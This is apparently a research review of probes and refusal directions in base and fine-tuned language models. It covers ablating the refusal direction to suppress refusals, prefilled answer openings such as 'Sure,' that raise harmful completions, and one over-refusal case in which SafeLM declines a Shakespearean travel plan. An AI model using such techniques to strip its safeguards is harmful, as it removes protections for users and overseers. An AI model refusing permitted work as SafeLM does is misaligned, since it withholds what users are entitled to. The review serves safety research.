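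Changing the probe made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on new data, and logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the cleaned requests. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing goes further than their evidence. All these probes were trained on collections that differ in phrasing and vocabulary, so they could tell them apart without detecting harm. The activations may well contain information about harm that a probe could learn to use from better-matched examples.

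Wang and colleagues also asked three of the instruct models directly whether requests were safe. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the requests in each of four collections. This suggests that the models can recognise harm even where the probes do not. But the test used the original collections rather than the cleaned requests, so alarming words could have helped the models too.

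### Why a nearly random network scores 0.9

Maruyama and Pace (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the finished instruct model. For each of seven kinds of harm in BeaverTails, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15, using 1,000 harmful requests from that category and harmless requests from Alpaca. The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialisation, before the model could have learned what any word means. They had expected it to rise as the model learned.

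An untrained network can do this because it still gives every token its own random vector. With random weights, attention tends to mix the vectors from earlier positions fairly evenly, and the residual stream carries the mixture forward. Leaving aside what the MLPs add, an activation x is then roughly a sum of the vectors e_t for the words in the request, each multiplied by its count c_t:

x ≈ Σ c_t · e_t

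A probe with direction w therefore gives:

w·x ≈ Σ c_t · (w·e_t)

This has the same form as the text-only classifier, with w·e_t as the weight for word t. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the typical cosine between two vectors is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a probe can give "bomb" a large weight and hardly change the weight for "bread". For a difference-of-means direction, w·e_t is roughly proportional to how much more often the word occurs in the harmful requests than in the harmless ones. The probe can therefore use the word counts even though the network has mixed them together.

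Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test requests without changing their meaning, to remove the shared vocabulary. On the reworded requests, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it rose unevenly over training and was high again after post-training. This is better evidence that the model learns something about harm, because later checkpoints did well where early ones did not. But an untrained network should score about 0.5 if no shortcuts remain, and the rewriting kept much of the sentence structure. It may also have introduced a new difference in style, because the instructions called for obscure slang or clinical terms in the harmful requests and formal or technical terms in the harmless ones.

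Testing the probe on harmful requests from another collection, MaliciousInstruct, did not solve the problem either, because some early checkpoints still scored unexpectedly high. Two collections of harmful requests can share conventions that everyday instructions lack.

The clearest results came from Wang and colleagues' altered requests. When the test set contrasted original harmful requests with their cleaned versions, the untrained network's AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and it rose more steadily with training. When the harmless requests were the reworded versions, AUROC was again high at early checkpoints. Rewording only the harmless requests had created a new difference in style. Wang and colleagues' probes may have benefited from the same difference when they classified 96% of the reworded requests as harmless, so that result doesn't show that the probes had begun to detect harm.

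The results on cleaned requests also qualify Wang and colleagues' finding. A direction can rank harmful originals above their cleaned versions even if a fixed threshold flags both. That ranking would not show how much of each request the model uses. A trained model could go beyond matching words by treating "explosive" much like "bomb", yet still not identify what someone is asking for.

Maruyama and Pace also shuffled the labels 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.512, close to chance, but at later checkpoints single runs could score far above or below chance. A single shuffled run is therefore a poor control for a difference-of-means direction. They also tested whether a direction could separate true statements about cities from false ones. The AUROC for this truth direction began much lower than for harm and rose gradually, which fits the idea that the high early scores for harm came from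 the datasets.

The early directions were also poor at controlling behaviour. When Maruyama and Pace added them to the finished instruct model, it either produced incoherent text or did not change its refusals in the expected way. Directions from about 100,000 pretraining steps onward had modest effects on refusal, and those from after post-training had much larger ones.

### Does the refusal direction track register?

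Requests and answers also differ in register, or style of writing, such as a command, a plain statement or an apology. Even the refusal direction may therefore track register rather than danger. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation for openings such as "Sure, here are the steps" from the average for openings such as "I'm sorry, but". The resulting direction would reflect every difference between an apology and a set of instructions. If collections of harmful requests also contain more direct commands, the direction could appear to rank requests by danger when it was partly ranking them by form.

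A good test varies register and harm separately. For example, it could include a command to write a guide to forging passports, a command to write a guide to renewing them, and a plain statement about each activity. If a direction's score changes more between commands and statements than between forging and renewing, register has the larger effect.

Such a result would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the direction as a general scale of danger, but it would not show that the model has no linear information about harm. A direction can respond strongly to register and still separate harmful commands from harmless ones, and a request filter mostly receives commands like these. A few dozen handwritten examples would also be too few to be conclusive, since swapping one word can change how rare or technical a text is as well as how harmful it is.

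The argument is weaker against the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because they compared two sets of instructions rather than refusals with agreements, and they chose the direction by its effect on refusal. Finer differences in phrasing could still have influenced the direction, as they influenced Wang and colleagues' probes. Matched pairs are a better test because the two requests in a pair usually have the same form.

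### What matched pairs show

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair shared a topic, but one was harmful and the other legitimate. For example, one might be about deploying a piece of malware and the other about analysing it during an authorised investigation. All five models were instruct models, two of them modified to weaken refusal. Schwarz computed a difference-of-means direction for each model from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests.

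The table gives the AUROC on an ordinary test set and on the main set of 70 pairs. The last row covers three of the models and uses classifiers trained on other matched pairs.

| Training data | Test data | Probes | Text-only word classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Ordinary requests | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
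| Matched pairs | Matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.954–0.955 |

The middle row is evidence that the probes do more than count words. On the matched pairs, the text-only classifiers were close to chance, while the probes kept much of their ability to rank requests. They gave the harmful request in a pair the higher score 83% to 93% of the time.

The probes were still unusable as filters. At the thresholds Schwarz had set on the ordinary data, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same probes had blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, where Wang and colleagues' probes had raised false alarms on 40% to 80%. A probe with a low false-alarm rate on XSTest may therefore still block legitimate work on a dangerous topic. Other classifiers trained on the same ordinary data blocked no more than 21% of the legitimate requests,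 but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs raised the probes' AUROC to at least 0.98, so the activations contained information that the original probes had not used. However, text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.95. Language models had written the candidate pairs, and the wording evidently revealed many of the labels. Schwarz estimated how much the activations added beyond the text, and the results for all three models were consistent with no gain.

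The pairs in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* give more direct evidence about base models, but they could have a similar weakness. While Claude wrote the general-harm pairs, Wu and Wei tracked words that appeared too often on one side and had later pairs use them on the other. After these corrections, among about 523,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 7,377. The filters also rejected harmless requests that contained phrases such as "without getting caught", but not harmful ones. With a million labels, a probe could learn many small cues of this kind.

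Word cues don't easily explain why probes did so much better on larger models. Every model receives the same words, and even an untrained network preserves much of the word-count information. On the largest Qwen2.5 base model, the all-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with only 120 labels, thousands of times fewer than it needed on the smallest. A probe is unlikely to learn thousands of weak word cues from so few examples. More plausibly, the meaning of a request is easier to read from the activations of larger base models, although those activations need not encode a general concept of harm.

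Probes on base models have also outperformed text-only classifiers, but by widely varying margins. In Tsatsos's experiments, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on other prompts. On those other prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

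## Do base models refuse harmful requests on their own?

Many base models refuse harmful requests at least some of the time. Researchers used to assume that models learn this only in fine-tuning, and Arditi and colleagues described refusal that way. In September 2024, four interpretability researchers tested that assumption on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%, so fine-tuning roughly doubled the rate. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. Another group had already recorded refusals by the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, but the four researchers also tested what inside the models produced the refusals.

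The harmful requests were 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Each model chose the most probable token at every step, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it counts answers that apologize and then help. It also doesn't separate unwillingness from inability, since an answer can begin with "I cannot" in either case. The team read some of the answers as a check, but 48% is still a rough figure.

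### Adding and removing the refusal direction

The team used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a difference-of-means direction in each base model and another in its chat version. Adding either direction to the base model's activations raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but also made the base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. The base models could therefore already produce refusals when such a direction was added, whether or not the two directions were the same.

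The team then removed the direction from the base models:

c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

Here c is an activation and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The product c · r̂ measures how much of c lies along r̂, and the subtraction removes that part. If c = (0.9, 0.4) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 0.86 and the result is (0.384, −0.288), which has no component along r̂. The team did this at every layer and every token so that later layers couldn't reintroduce the direction.

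In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the ablation nearly eliminated refusals, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In LLaMA 1 7B, removing either direction made little difference. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, removing the chat model's direction worked but removing the base model's did not. Refusal in the LLaMA 1 base model may depend on several directions, or on one that this method didn't find.

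LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. When the team steered LLaMA 1 with its own direction, it often gave what they called "incompetent refusals", in which the model declines because it supposedly doesn't understand the request or can't help. Such answers may have little to do with harm. However, LLaMA 1's unsteered refusals did depend on the request. It refused about half of the harmful requests but at most about 10% of the harmless ones, since the three base models refused only 3% of those on average. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could explain some of the differences.

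### Where the refusals come from

Base models that refuse harmful requests probably learned to do so from ChatGPT's answers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted its answers online, including its refusals, and later models learned from that text. Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and Olmo 3 all date from after the release, and Olmo 3's training data is public. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 documents from that data with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". People also write the first two phrases, so some of these documents may not come from chatbots.

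Developers may also have added examples of assistant behavior to the pretraining data on purpose. The Qwen team reported that Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions for many tasks and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Little is public about Qwen 1.5's training data, but if the team did the same there, the base model had already seen something close to post-training data.

A third explanation is data filtering, which Google used to reduce unsafe text in Gemma 2's pretraining data. If a corpus contains few documents in which someone helps with a harmful request, a refusal becomes a relatively more likely continuation. The researcher who suggested this later withdrew it as the main explanation because of the results for LLaMA 1.

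Finally, base models may learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. People online often say that they can't help, frequently because they don't know how. The format also matters, because a base model that sees "User:", a request and then "Assistant:" has to predict what an assistant would say. A respectable assistant would probably turn down a request to help with a crime, though a criminal's assistant might accept it. This may be why Nguyen found little or no preference for harmlessness in base models when measuring it on the user's turn.

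In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in instruct models that separates the default assistant from other characters, such as ghosts and bards. In base models, the same direction mainly promotes helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches. This gives some support to the idea that post-training builds the assistant partly from human characters that the base model already knows. But one of the base models they studied, Gemma 2 27B, could also have learned about AI assistants from text generated by ChatGPT.

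Older models are better evidence. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, and the rest of its corpus, such as books and code, probably contains few chatbot refusals. The team also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection released in 2020. In a plain user-and-assistant format, it refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt that introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these were incompetent refusals. The system prompt may have made Pythia decline requests in general, so the 100% figure is hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt.

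A base model can therefore refuse without having trained on ChatGPT's text. That text probably still contributes to the refusals of newer models, which sound much more like a chatbot's. The ablation results are consistent with this, since the method worked on the two newer models and failed on LLaMA 1. But the three models also differ in size, ability and training data, so the results don't show how much each cause contributes.

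### How much the prompt format matters

Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows that a single refusal rate means little for a base model. The team had a similar problem with Gemma 2 9B, which mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when prompted with Gemma's own chat template. It gave usable answers after they changed the template's "model" label to "assistant" and added colons.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of small changes more carefully. They gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the 450 XSTest prompts in a plain user-and-assistant format and sampled eight answers to each. In some runs they also supplied the first few tokens of the answer and let the model continue. A classifier, WildGuard, separately labeled whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

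| Start of the answer | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay," on the same line | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop, a blank line, then "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| A blank line, then "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

With nothing supplied beyond the request, the base model refused more than half of the unsafe requests but few of the safe ones, even though the safe ones contained alarming words. It was therefore not reacting to those words alone. The probes in *False Sense of Security*, by contrast, often flagged such safe requests as harmful. The base model still failed to refuse many unsafe requests, though some of the answers that WildGuard didn't count as refusals weren't harmful and may have been off topic.

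Refusals more than doubled when "Okay" was followed by a full stop and a blank line instead of a comma. Olmo's later pretraining data includes synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". When a blank line follows it, the word seems to lead the model to reason about the request before answering. In one case, the model described a question about committing a massacre as "a serious and illegal question" and refused. When the text continued on the same line, "Okay," more often began a helpful answer.

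Wang and colleagues write the probability of an answer as the probability of its opening c times the probability of the rest given that opening. The refusal rate for a request x is then an average over openings:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(refuse | x, c)

How often a model opens with an apology can change a great deal even if the way it continues each opening stays the same. When Wang and colleagues supplied "I'm sorry" as the opening, all but 7 of about 1,600 answers to unsafe requests were refusals. Suppose a model began half its answers with "I'm sorry" and half with "Sure,", and refused 99.6% of the time after the first and 17.7% after the second. It would refuse 59% of the time overall. If training raised the share of apologies to 80%, the refusal rate would rise to 83%, although the model would continue each opening just as before. This example is simplified, because an apology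 is already most of a refusal and WildGuard classified the answers with the supplied words included. Still, it shows how post-training could greatly increase refusals without teaching the model a new way to refuse.

These effects depend on the training data. In the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, "Sure" and "I'm sorry" worked much as they did in Olmo, but "Okay" after a blank line reduced refusals. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training data and retrained the model. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%, because the model had learned to associate the word with reasoning. They did not run a similar experiment on refusals. Training a model on a corpus without chatbot refusals would test the ChatGPT explanation much more directly than comparing old models with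 new ones.

### Putting safety into pretraining on purpose

Some developers now deliberately add safety training to the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way. Classifiers first scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as educational text that explains the risks. It turned the most harmful documents into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then rewrote those conversations as articles about ethics. The researchers also scattered a warning token through unsafe passages. When SafeLM writes, an optional search procedure drops continuations that are likely to lead to this token.

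Before any post-training, SafeLM's attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts it completed in a harmful way) was 11%, compared with 44% for a model with ordinary pretraining. The prompts were unfinished texts rather than requests, so these rates don't measure how often SafeLM refuses.

After the same safety fine-tuning, both models had attack success rates close to zero. The difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how the attack success rate after this last step changed as they added each kind of pretraining data.

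| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | about 8% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result is evidence against the idea that filtering alone makes base models refuse. But the models tested had already been through two rounds of fine-tuning, and Google's filter for Gemma 2 was probably less strict.

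Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found another problem with filtering. They built a small world of invented drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful requests ask which drug would cause a dangerous effect. They deleted every statement that directly answered such a request but kept statements about what each drug does, and the model could still work backwards from these. Even after fine-tuning to refuse, it gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the start of the answer. Deleting every mention of a dangerous effect almost solved the problem, but it cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%.

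Li and colleagues trained a model to check the safety of text as it writes. They split each pretraining document into pieces of up to about 100 words and had a small safety classifier label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the type of harm if unsafe. They inserted each label after its piece. To unsafe labels they added a token that ends the text, so the model also learned to stop there. In base models with 1.7 billion parameters, this training reduced the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%. With short hints about the next piece of text also included, the rate was 1.01%.

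Their ordinary base model had a rate of 9.89%, while Maini and colleagues' had 44% on the same kind of prompts. The two models had different training data, and the grading may have differed, so only comparisons within each study are very informative. A model that makes these safety judgments doesn't necessarily refuse, because it can write half a sentence of harmful advice before judging it unsafe and stopping.

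The improvement didn't survive ordinary post-training, but pretraining on verdicts did help when the fine-tuning data also contained them. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. With verdicts only in the pretraining data, the attack succeeded 65.5% of the time, about the same as the 64.2% without any verdicts. With verdicts only in the fine-tuning data, it succeeded 17.7% of the time, and with verdicts in both, 7.5%. Unrestricted fine-tuning by users still raised that last model's attack success rate on another set of harmful requests, to 20.75% with mathematics problems and 79.5% with harmful examples.

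Safety pretraining may also lead to over-refusal. Maini and colleagues found no increase on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. But when Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuned SafeLM on everyday instructions, it gave helpful answers to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model. For example, it refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare because this would not be "culturally appropriate".

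### Transferring the safety to other models

Pretraining a new model for every use would be expensive. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to models with ordinary pretraining. In their method, on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and SafeLM, as the teacher, gives its own probabilities for every next token along the way. When both models have the same vocabulary, training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities p and the teacher's q, summed over the tokens of the answer:

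D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the student gives "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The penalty for this difference is 0.83. If the student moves to 10% and 90%, the penalty falls to 0.02. It is largest when the student gives a high probability to words that the teacher gives a low probability. Because the student generates the answers, the teacher's probabilities can be used to correct the mistakes it makes in practice.

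The students also trained on ordinary conversations and refusals so they would follow instructions. The table shows the average attack success rate on four benchmarks before and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher, after safety fine-tuning | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
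| SmolLM2-1.7B, safety fine-tuning only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety fine-tuning only | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with SafeLM as teacher | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety fine-tuning only | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.5% |

The students kept part of SafeLM's resistance to later fine-tuning without its poor general ability. The transfer worked less well for the Llama models, which split text into different tokens. It also depended on the method, since SmolLM2 had an attack success rate of 15.47% after fine-tuning when it learned from answers SafeLM had written, slightly worse than with safety fine-tuning alone. The SmolLM2 student lost its advantage if at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful. Shang and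 colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher, so other teachers might give different results.

### Is there still a base model without safety training?

The base version of SafeLM has only been pretrained, but its pretraining data includes conversations that Maini and colleagues created to teach refusal. It learned from them by predicting the next token, just as a model does in supervised fine-tuning. The term "base model" therefore means only that training stopped after pretraining, and such a model may already have learned to refuse. Conversely, Shang and colleagues use later training to add a kind of safety that originally came from pretraining.

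Most recent base models probably fall between SafeLM and Pythia. Their developers may not have intended to teach refusal in pretraining, but the data can contain chatbot answers, instructions and filtered web text. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore shows what post-training added to the effects of that data, not what safety training adds to a model that has had none.

The same problem affects the evidence from probes. All 20 base models in Wu and Wei's main results came out after ChatGPT, so the probes' high scores don't show that ordinary human writing is enough for a model to learn to separate harmful from harmless requests. Repeating the experiment on Pythia or LLaMA 1 would be a cleaner test. A high score would be strong evidence that human writing is enough, but a low one would be hard to interpret because these older models are also less capable.

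## Does fine-tuning build the refusal direction or reuse one?

In many instruct models, one direction in the activations has a large effect on refusal. Fine-tuning may have connected an existing direction in the base model to refusal, or it may have built most of the direction itself. The evidence suggests a mixture. Base models already carry a signal for harm, and fine-tuned models probably use it. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo-3 7B, the direction that controls refusal after fine-tuning seems to be largely new. One small Qwen model looks more like a case of reuse.

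The answer affects what a probe on a base model can be used for. If fine-tuning reuses a direction, a probe fitted before fine-tuning could both detect harmful requests and show how close the fine-tuned model is to refusing them. If fine-tuning builds a new direction, the same probe might still detect harmful requests but reveal little about whether the model will refuse them.

### The refusal direction as a probe on base models

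The main evidence for reuse comes from Arditi and colleagues. They took the refusal directions of four chat models and ran harmful and harmless instructions through each chat model and its base model. At every layer, they computed the cosine between the activation x and the refusal direction r:

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (|x| |r|)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In both the base and chat models, the cosine was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it.

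In effect, they used each refusal direction as a frozen probe for harm. The result shows that harmful and harmless requests differ along that direction in the base model. They didn't add or remove the direction in the base models, so the result doesn't show that those models use it to refuse.

The researchers added a newline after each instruction and read the activations there. The base models saw no chat template, and the chat models saw only the part of the template that comes before the instruction. The comparison therefore covers the moment just after a model reads a request, before any template tokens that lead into the answer. Two models could look alike at that point and still differ in what they do next.

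### OLMo-3 before and after post-training

The best evidence that fine-tuning builds the refusal direction comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Its main model is OLMo-3 7B, which has released checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. Reblitz-Richardson used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction in the base model and another in the instruct model. Both directions came from layer 16 of 32, at a template token just before the answer. The cosine similarity between them was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

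That number needs a comparison, because almost any two random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular.

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated directions, if activations varied equally in all directions | 0.012 |
| Unrelated directions that follow the real spread of the activations, 95th percentile | 0.070 |
| Base model's direction and the instruct model's refusal direction | 0.155 |
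| Moral subspace, base model and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |

The second row is the fairer baseline for chance. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated directions overlap more than purely random ones. The measured cosine is about twice that baseline, which means the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

Noisy estimates could also make two similar directions look different. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the prompts in half and compared the directions from the two halves. The reliability was 0.99 for both models, and correcting for noise raised the cosine only to 0.156. Across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form without moving towards the later refusal direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

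The moral subspace in the last row is a set of three directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later stages left it there. This is still far from the 0.155 for refusal, and the comparison is fair because both figures describe change from the base model to the instruct model. Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises the contrast between 0.155 and 0.999, but the 0.999 is the subspace's cosine with its final form and describes change within pretraining.

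Even this comparison mixes two token positions. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, which a base model handles well, but the refusal direction comes from a template token. The base model is probably unfamiliar with the template, so its activations there might differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. Measuring how far another direction moves at the same token would show how much this matters.

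Maruyama and Pace's weak steering results with pretraining directions from the same model point the same way.

### What do OLMo-3's refusals depend on?

Even if fine-tuning builds a new refusal direction, that direction could still depend on information the model had before fine-tuning. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one request asks for help embezzling from an employer and the other asks for help keeping honest records. Reblitz-Richardson swapped part of the activations between the two requests and measured how far the model's internal state moved along the refusal direction and along a second direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

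Swapping everything gives the full effect. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the part of the activations that lies along k directions of moral content:

R(k) = effect of swapping k moral directions / effect of swapping everything

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
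| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than on the wider moral information the model uses to judge right and wrong.

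This conclusion is stronger than the results justify. The harm direction accounts for only about a third of the effect. The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain. On the closest available measure it was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. At layer 12 the gap was much smaller, with shares of 0.53 for judgement and 0.43 for refusal. The experiment also measures movement inside the model rather than actual refusals. On a separate set of requests with increasingly harmful intent, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the worst ones.

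Another test suggests that judgement and refusal are not fully separate in this model. Removing the moral-judgement direction at layer 16 raised the number of refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while removing any of five random directions changed no refusals.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. At layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, whereas removing the refusal direction eliminated them in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to share more with moral judgement and to depend less on one direction. The swapping test was inconclusive for Qwen2.5-7B,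 and the evidence for a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, is only correlational. The evidence that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal therefore comes mainly from OLMo-3.

The swaps took place in the finished models, so they don't show whether the harm signal is the one a probe finds in the base model. But the OLMo-3 results fit a simple account in which pretraining supplies much of the information about harm and post-training builds a new direction that turns that information into refusals.

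### Moving directions between models

A cosine measures only the angle between two directions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model's direction can control refusal in a fine-tuned model. They computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, choosing the layer and token that worked best. They removed the direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones.

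The table shows the percentage of answers that began with a common refusal phrase.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
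| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

Llama-3.1-8B Instruct is the clearest case. Removing its own refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, while removing the base model's direction hardly changed them. Adding the base model's direction to harmless requests also had little effect. The cosine similarity between the two directions was very low, as in OLMo-3.

However, the base direction wasn't very effective in the Llama base model either. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction only lowered this to 17%. Adding it did have some effect, making the model refuse 59% of harmless requests. But if the method didn't find the direction behind the base model's own refusals, we can't conclude much from the base direction's failure in the instruct model. The Llama directions also came from different template tokens, which could have lowered both the cosine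 similarity and the transfer.

Tülu 3 8B SFT is the research institute Ai2's supervised fine-tune of the same Llama base model, not an earlier version of Meta's instruct model. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than in the base model, but removing that direction had no effect. So adding a direction can cause a model to refuse even if the model can refuse without it. Du and colleagues suggest that Tülu may be easier to push into refusing. If so, other directions might have had a similar effect. Steering with random directions of the same length would test this.

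Removing Tülu's refusal direction lowered its refusals only from 99% to 79%, but removing the same direction from Meta's instruct model lowered that model's refusals from 98% to 36%. Two developers started from the same base model, and their models ended up with related refusal directions. The similarity could come from the base model or from similar training data.

Du and colleagues also count Qwen 1.5 0.5B as evidence that the refusal direction changed, but it only partly supports this. Removing the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction to harmless requests was less effective at inducing refusals.

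### Directions for truth transfer much better

Du and colleagues ran similar tests with directions that separate true statements from false ones, using Llama-3.1-8B and its two fine-tuned versions. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The base model's probe, applied to the instruct model's activations without retraining, stayed within four percentage points of the accuracy of the instruct model's own probe and was more accurate on three of the six datasets.

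The base model's truth direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues showed the model a statement and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over false statements. If this average is P before steering and P′ afterwards, the effect is:

effect = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

For example, if steering moves the average from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect is 1.62 / 1.8, or 0.9. A value of 1 would mean that the steered model labeled the false statements true with probability 1. For true statements, the score measures the equivalent shift toward false. Across the six datasets, effects ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with the instruct model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction.

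These results make it less likely that post-training rearranges the activations so much that no direction transfers. Llama's truth direction transferred to the post-trained model, even though its base refusal direction had little effect there.

The refusal test is harder than the truth test, though. Four worked examples in the prompt showed every model how to label statements, so the base model could already do that task, but it refused only 21% of harmful requests. Truth directions may transfer better partly because the base model already had the behaviour that researchers were trying to control. A fairer test would use a base model that refuses often.

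### Which stage of training adds the direction?

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared five released checkpoints of a smaller and older model, OLMo-2 1B: the base model, the models after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, and two later versions. Labunets used 60 harmful requests and computed a refusal direction at every layer.

Removing the base model's refusal direction changed almost nothing, partly because the model rarely refused. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every request, and its refusal direction was already very similar to the final checkpoint's. But removing this direction reduced refusals much less than it did in later checkpoints.

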